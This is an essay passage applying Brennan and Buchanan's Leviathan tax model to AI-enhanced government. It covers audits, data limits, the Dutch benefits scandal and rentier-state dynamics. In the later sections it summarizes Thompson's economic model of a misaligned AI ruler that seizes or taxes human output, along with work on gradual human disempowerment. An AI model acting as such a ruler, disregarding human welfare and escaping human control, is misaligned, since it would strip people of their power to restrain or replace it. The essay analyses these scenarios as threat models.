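In the invented example of taxpayers A and B, tailored schedules raised twice as much as separate flat rates. Tailoring could therefore matter more to a Leviathan than any effect of AI on Y0 or η, but it is also the furthest of these changes from current practice. Tax agencies use predictions about individuals mainly to decide whom to inspect, and laws still set rates for whole classes of people.

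Even under a uniform tax schedule, a tax agency can in effect charge people different rates on hidden income by auditing some more often than others. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and anyone caught hiding income pays the tax plus an equal fine. If A has a 10 percent chance of being audited and B has a 50 percent chance, and audits always find hidden income, A can expect to pay 6 percent on hidden income and B 30 percent. Audit rates make no difference to what people owe if they declare everything.

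Governments also predict how taxpayers as a group will respond to policy changes. According to Mittra and colleagues, agencies in Australia, Britain and Brazil combine electronic reporting with machine learning to forecast the effects of such changes. Even without tailoring, a Leviathan could use these forecasts to find its revenue-maximizing rate, which depends on η. Brennan and Buchanan assume in their formulas that the government can find this rate.

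AI could also help design taxes. Economists use microsimulation models, which apply a proposed tax rule to records of individual people or firms to calculate who would pay what. Mittra and colleagues describe how a large language model could translate a proposal, such as a change in the VAT threshold for small businesses, into rules for such a simulation, then generate and compare many variants. That example is a general rule, not a tax tailored to individuals. They cite 2025 work by Karten and colleagues on combining language models with simulations to evaluate fiscal policy. The government's choice of goal matters more than the software. It could ask for the tax that raises a fixed sum with the least damage, as orthodox theory recommends, or for the one that raises the most revenue.

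Better software may not stop people from avoiding individually tailored taxes. Under separate rates, B pays more than A because he is less responsive to taxes. If B knows that the government infers this from his past behavior, he can work less for a while to look like A. The government would need information about B that he could not easily fake. For taxes on goods, Brennan and Buchanan thought that monitoring what each person consumes would cost too much. AI might reduce that cost, but it would not stop people who face low rates from buying for others.

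### Whether more capacity means more taxation

History offers some support for the view that governments grow when technology lets them. In *Government Growth*, Tullock pointed out that outside wartime, American federal spending stayed at around 2 to 3 percent of national product until about 1930, then rose steadily. Theories in which government always grows cannot explain this long stability. Tullock suspected that the welfare state caused the change.

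In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, Cowen (2021) argues that large government was impossible before railroads and telegraphs extended officials' reach and better record-keeping let them track individuals. The British government did not organize its papers into files until 1868. Industrial economies were also easier to tax, because factories were hard to move and regular businesses kept accounts. Government grew quickly once these technologies spread, which suggests to Cowen that the pressure for growth already existed.

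This resembles a Leviathan held back by a small tax base, but Cowen attributes much of the pressure to voters. He argues that a democratic government cannot stay large against the wishes of a substantial majority. He considers technology necessary but not sufficient for large government, and warns that future technologies could make government larger or smaller. A reply on Econlib suggested that information technology favors decentralization more than industrial technology did. Becker and Mulligan, in a chapter of Hall and Khoo (2021), *Essays on Government Growth*, conclude that more efficient tax collection may have helped American government grow between 1890 and 1980, but also emphasize the growing political power of older people.

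A government that serves its citizens could use the same technology to lower tax rates. With Y0 at 120 and η at 0.8, it could raise the original 25 at a rate of about 0.26 instead of 0.5. The excess burden, which is ηt²Y0/2 in the model, would fall from 12.5 to about 3.3. Taxes would rise for people who used to hide income and fall for everyone else.

Citizens might also want the extra revenue. If government took the full 37.5 and α stayed at 0.8, spending on public goods would rise from 20 to 30. That could be worth the cost in a country whose schools and hospitals are short of money because its government cannot collect the taxes it is owed. AI could also cut compliance costs, which may reach 15 percent of turnover for the smallest firms, according to Mittra and colleagues. But digital enforcement doesn't automatically lower these costs. Mittra and colleagues cite research on a new VAT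 reporting system under which small firms spent more on compliance than they paid in tax.

McKee (2021), in *High Tax Compliance Results in Smaller Government*, argues that better compliance restrains public spending. People who evade taxes get public services at a discount, so they ask for more of them. If everyone paid in full, voters would want fewer services. This argument depends on voters' demands setting the budget. McKee accepts that if government instead spends whatever it collects, as a Leviathan does, evasion keeps spending down.

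Taxpayers can use AI too. TaxGPT, a private tool trained on American tax law, answers questions with legal citations, and similar software could help people find deductions that once required an adviser only the rich could afford. IGC warns that people may also learn to game a predictable enforcement system. Both effects would raise η. If AI increased the visible base to 120 but taxpayers' tools raised η from 1 to 1.2, maximum revenue would be 120/(4 × 1.2) = 25, the same as before.

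## What could still restrain an AI-enhanced government

If AI makes taxes harder to avoid, citizens will depend more on other restraints, such as constitutional rules. A government may also hold back because it needs its citizens' work and money, fears that they will leave, or profits from keeping them productive. AI could weaken each of these restraints.

### Who enforces the constitution

Brennan and Buchanan assume that a constitution binds government, and they set aside enforcement problems as a distraction from their subject. They also assume that government will not get around limits on taxation by other means, such as seizing property. As they point out, seizing a house has the same effect as buying it and taxing the owner the full price.

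A rule restrains a ruler only if enough people act on it. If a judge strikes down a tax, officials still have to stop collecting it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even totalitarian states depend on people in this way. Police and soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and a ruler can't badly mistreat the population they come from. AI that did their work would remove both restraints. It would also reduce the ruler's need to buy the army's support, one of the constraints Brennan said the book had left out.

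Older technology strengthened rulers' control over officials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) cites a study of the American federal bureaucracy, which grew between 1817 and 1905 as railroads and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor. AI has also strengthened governments' control over citizens. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) cites research on local governments in China that bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and succeeded in quelling it.

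When software carries out orders, the power to refuse them passes to whoever controls the software, which may be a private company. The AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where the government argued that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, an argument that could also be made about a soldier's ability to refuse orders.

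Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cites this dispute in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026). He fears that national-security agencies will try to keep the most advanced AI for themselves. Ball opposes nearly all AI regulation, but he expects the state to step in once AI can cause catastrophes, so he wants to define the state's role narrowly in advance. He proposes placing private institutions between the state and the AI companies. These institutions would face the same enforcement problem as a constitution, because they could mediate only as long as the government let them.

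### Limits on what government may know

Rules on data can restrain a government before it has an order to enforce. A tax agency can't assess income it doesn't know about, so a rule against combining records works much like a limit on the tax base. The rule also makes it harder to single people out for audits, and selective audits can undermine a uniform tax schedule.

The US Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after a government committee warned that computerized records could threaten basic liberties. The committee worried less about break-ins than about people with authorized access using the records for other purposes. According to Salvaggio's *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (2025), the Act kept agencies from sharing personal data without clear justification and oversight.

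In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, began consolidating data from several agencies. In March, Salvaggio reported that DOGE had first worked under a memorandum that ruled out pursuing individual taxpayers' records, but then claimed a right to them in order to find fraud. A federal judge declined to issue a preliminary injunction blocking DOGE's access to Treasury data, reasoning that an increased risk of a data breach was not enough to justify one. Courts often wait for evidence of harm, whereas Brennan and Buchanan wanted rules that would prevent it. The Privacy Act is also an ordinary statute, so Congress can amend it.

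The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Error 404*, a 2023 article on the draft Act, counted at least 70 AI systems in the tax agencies of 18 member states. The draft kept systems intended for administrative purposes out of the high-risk category for law enforcement. *Error 404* argues that this distinction can't work for taxes, because a tax crime is usually an administrative offense committed on purpose, and software that flags a suspicious return can't determine whether the taxpayer meant to cheat. Agencies therefore use the same systems for both kinds of offense, and any harm from a system has already happened by the time they know which kind they have found.

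The article's main example is a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, which the tax agency administered. A predictive model could stop a family's payments and demand back everything the family had received, without human input. Parents had to repay €35,000 on average. The model was wrong in 94 percent of cases, partly because it treated people who were not Dutch as more likely to commit fraud. No official had to decide whether to take each family's money, so none had a chance to refuse. The entire cabinet resigned after the scandal broke, but by then there were an estimated 40,000 victims.

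Slovakia's Constitutional Court set a stricter standard in a case about eKasa, the country's system of online cash registers. It ruled that machine learning had increased the state's surveillance powers so much that using them required a specific legal framework and safeguards.

Data limits also have drawbacks. Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that privacy rules make it unnecessarily hard for government to adopt AI. The Foundation for American Innovation article warns that constitutional rights will shift the most extreme monitoring to companies, because they face fewer restrictions. If government can then buy what the companies learn, the limits achieve little.

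### A government that needs its citizens

Chapter 7 of *The Power to Tax* describes a restraint that would work without judges or police. Earlier chapters treat α, the share of revenue spent on public goods, as fixed. Here Brennan and Buchanan imagine a king who chooses α, gains nothing from public goods and keeps whatever he does not spend. If his revenue doesn't depend on what he provides, he provides nothing. But if the constitution lets him tax only cars, fuel and tires, he has to build roads to raise much revenue, because few people will buy a car if there are no roads.

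He will keep building until another dollar spent on roads brings in only one more dollar of tax. In an invented example, spending G billion dollars on roads allows him to collect 10√G billion in car taxes. His surplus in billions is

10√G − G,

which is largest when G is 25. He collects $50 billion, spends half on roads and keeps the other half. The book calls such a constitution "self-enforcing" because the king follows it out of self-interest.

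The tax has to suit the public good. A tax on car air conditioners would raise far too little to pay for roads, and if each extra dollar spent on roads brought in less than a dollar of tax, the king would build none. Some public goods may have no suitable tax. Governments can also choose a tax that rewards worse service. From 1974, the United States spent part of its federal gasoline tax on urban mass transit. Better transit reduces driving, and with it gasoline tax revenue, so transit officials could increase their funding by providing worse service.

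AI could break the link between revenue and public goods. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in education and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They compare a state funded by AI to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

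Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison while arguing for research on a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the small units of text that a language model reads and writes.) They want governments to pass the tax while those governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens. But the tax would make the state more dependent on AI revenue, which is also the source of the danger.

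The king's example supports the oil-state comparison only in part. Brennan and Buchanan suggest that a king who could levy a more general tax would use only that tax and spend the money on himself. That makes sense if the general tax already takes all that people can pay. But if he receives another $100 billion from AI companies, spending $25 billion on roads still brings in $50 billion, so he still builds them. α falls from 50 to 17 percent, but citizens have the same roads.

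They lose much more if AI also takes their jobs. If people can afford fewer cars and the tax brings in only 5√G, the king spends $6.25 billion on roads, a quarter as much. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of national income:

L/(1 + εL),

where L is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable labor responds to taxes. With ε at 0.5, a fall in L from 60 to 20 percent would cut the maximum from 46 to 18 percent of national income.

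AI revenue could still hurt citizens who kept their jobs by weakening their bargaining position. A king with $100 billion from AI could survive a tax strike that would once have ruined him. How much this matters depends on who rules. Chapter 7 also considers a king who benefits from law and order or cares about his subjects. Such a king would spend part of any new revenue on public goods. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

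How much a tax restrains government also depends on what is taxed. Irwin and colleagues would charge the token tax only on final consumption, not on AI that businesses use to produce something else. The tax would therefore raise money only if people could afford AI services, much as the king's tax depends on people who can afford cars. A tax on trade between AI companies would give government less reason to care whether citizens had any income.

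The state may also fail to collect much of this revenue. Carvalho expects that governments that lose income tax will have to "strike a deal" with the AI industry, which would gain power over what those governments fund. Rich families might also leave the market. In his example, a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and do its housework, leaving no sales or wages to tax. For Brennan and Buchanan, untaxed work at home helps everyone by holding down the common tax rate. But once these families had left the tax base entirely, the government would have no reason to keep rates low for their sake.

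### Exit when people are less productive

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which cites *The Power to Tax*, the economist Henry Thompson applies the logic of exit to AI. The ruler in his model is a misaligned AI rather than a government that uses AI. It is far stronger than any human government and gives no weight to human welfare. In one version, several such AIs rule neighboring territories. If one seizes everything, people move part of their production to a rival, so a sufficiently patient ruler takes less. The restraint disappears if the rulers collude, as it does when local governments in a federation form a cartel.

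People can leave only if they have somewhere to go. In Thompson's example, people produce zinc, so a rival government gains when they arrive. A government that relied on machines for its zinc would have less reason to admit them. Exit could protect AI companies better than people, since the companies may find it easier to move than their former workers do. Carvalho notes that a company can put its regional headquarters in a tax haven and have it charge subsidiaries elsewhere for intellectual property. He warns that competition between countries could drive down taxes on such companies.

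### The ruler's interest in what people produce

A ruler whom nobody can escape may still take less than everything, because if the ruler takes too much this year, people will produce less next year. The economist Mancur Olson called a secure ruler's stake in subjects' output an "encompassing interest." A Leviathan that sets its revenue-maximizing rate already allows for the effect of taxes on work, and Olson's idea extends this reasoning to future years.

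Thompson builds a model of this choice. A ruler that seizes everything gets S at once, but only s in each later period, because people then have less reason to produce. A ruler that taxes moderately gets T in every period. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar in the next period is worth to the ruler today. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The ruler therefore taxes if

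δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the drop in the ruler's income after a seizure, discounted by one period, and the right side is what the ruler gains today by seizing everything. With invented values of S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the ruler will choose to tax only if δ is at least 60/90, or 0.67. If each period is a year, that means discounting the future by at most 50 percent a year. If T falls to 15 because human output matters less, δ must be at least 0.94, and a ruler that discounts the future by more than about 6 percent a year will seize everything.

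The required δ rises when yearly output loses value faster than the things a ruler can seize at once, such as land and savings. That could happen if AI replaced human workers but still needed land for data centers and power plants. If the value of human output declined more generally, so that S, T and s all halved, the required δ would still be 0.67.

Thompson replies that even an AI that is better than people at everything would still gain from their output. Its computing power may be worth more in engineering than in mining, so it would do better to leave mining to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a rich country can gain from trade with a poor one even if the rich country is better at producing everything.

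But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people produce more than they use. Suppose a miner uses $30 of food, land and energy for each ton of zinc he produces. A machine can produce a ton for $10, including the value of anything else it could have done in that time. A ruler free to put the miner's food, land and energy to other uses saves $20 a ton by replacing him. Carvalho similarly warns that it could become more efficient to replace people with AI and robots, even in work where people have a comparative advantage. Thompson's reply weakens as computing power becomes less scarce and machines become cheaper.

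He also expects an AI ruler to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Human rulers die, and they can lose power. If a government has a 40 percent chance of losing power each year, and cares only about what it collects while in office, a dollar next year is worth at most 60 cents to it. Its δ is therefore at most 0.60, below the 0.67 needed in the first example. AI that made such a government harder to remove would raise δ and make confiscation less likely, but citizens would lose the ability to replace the government.

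An encompassing interest also guarantees very little. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, since an owner who wants his slaves' output has reason to keep them fed and healthy. But he shows how such an interest might support a constitution. A patient ruler might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trust the limit will produce more. This is one answer to the enforcement problem that Brennan and Buchanan set aside, as long as the ruler still values what people produce.

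In his bleakest case, the ruler has only one opportunity to take. People can produce just enough to live on until the ruler pays them in advance. The ruler will pay if its discount factor is at least I/E, where E is what it gains from trade and I is what it gets by ignoring people. If E is 50 and I is 40, the factor must be at least 0.8. If AI supplies most of what people used to sell and E falls to 42, the factor must be at least about 0.95. Once E is no greater than I, the ruler has no reason to pay, and refusing to work gives people no leverage.

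### A state too weak to govern

AI could also leave government with too little power. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI as capable as people could produce either a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to companies and other groups with powerful AI. They build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. The Foundation for American Innovation article contrasts Switzerland, which has a decentralized but effective government, with Afghanistan, where a weak state could not protect people from organized violence.

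Brennan and Buchanan use "Leviathan" differently, to mean a government that citizens limit with rules chosen in advance, and they assume that the state can collect taxes and keep order. In the narrow corridor, a weak state is itself a threat to liberty. The balance between state and society also has to be maintained continually, because new technology can strengthen one side faster than the other.

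The two frameworks can therefore lead to different advice. Someone worried only about a revenue-maximizing government would find a ban on AI in tax enforcement attractive. The Foundation for American Innovation article argues that liberal governments must adopt AI because it is spreading faster in the private sector, and that those that don't will lose ground and may eventually respond with a totalitarian crackdown. Ball is less sure that the state must keep all its current functions. He thinks AI may one day perform enough of them to make new forms of civilization possible, which intrigues him as a classical liberal and frightens him as a conservative.

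Bullock and colleagues want governments to use AI, but with privacy-protecting technology, new ways for citizens to take part and meaningful human oversight. Oversight would leave some officials able to refuse an order. It would also lose some of the speed that makes AI attractive to governments, and a government under pressure to collect more revenue or spend less would be tempted to remove the oversight.
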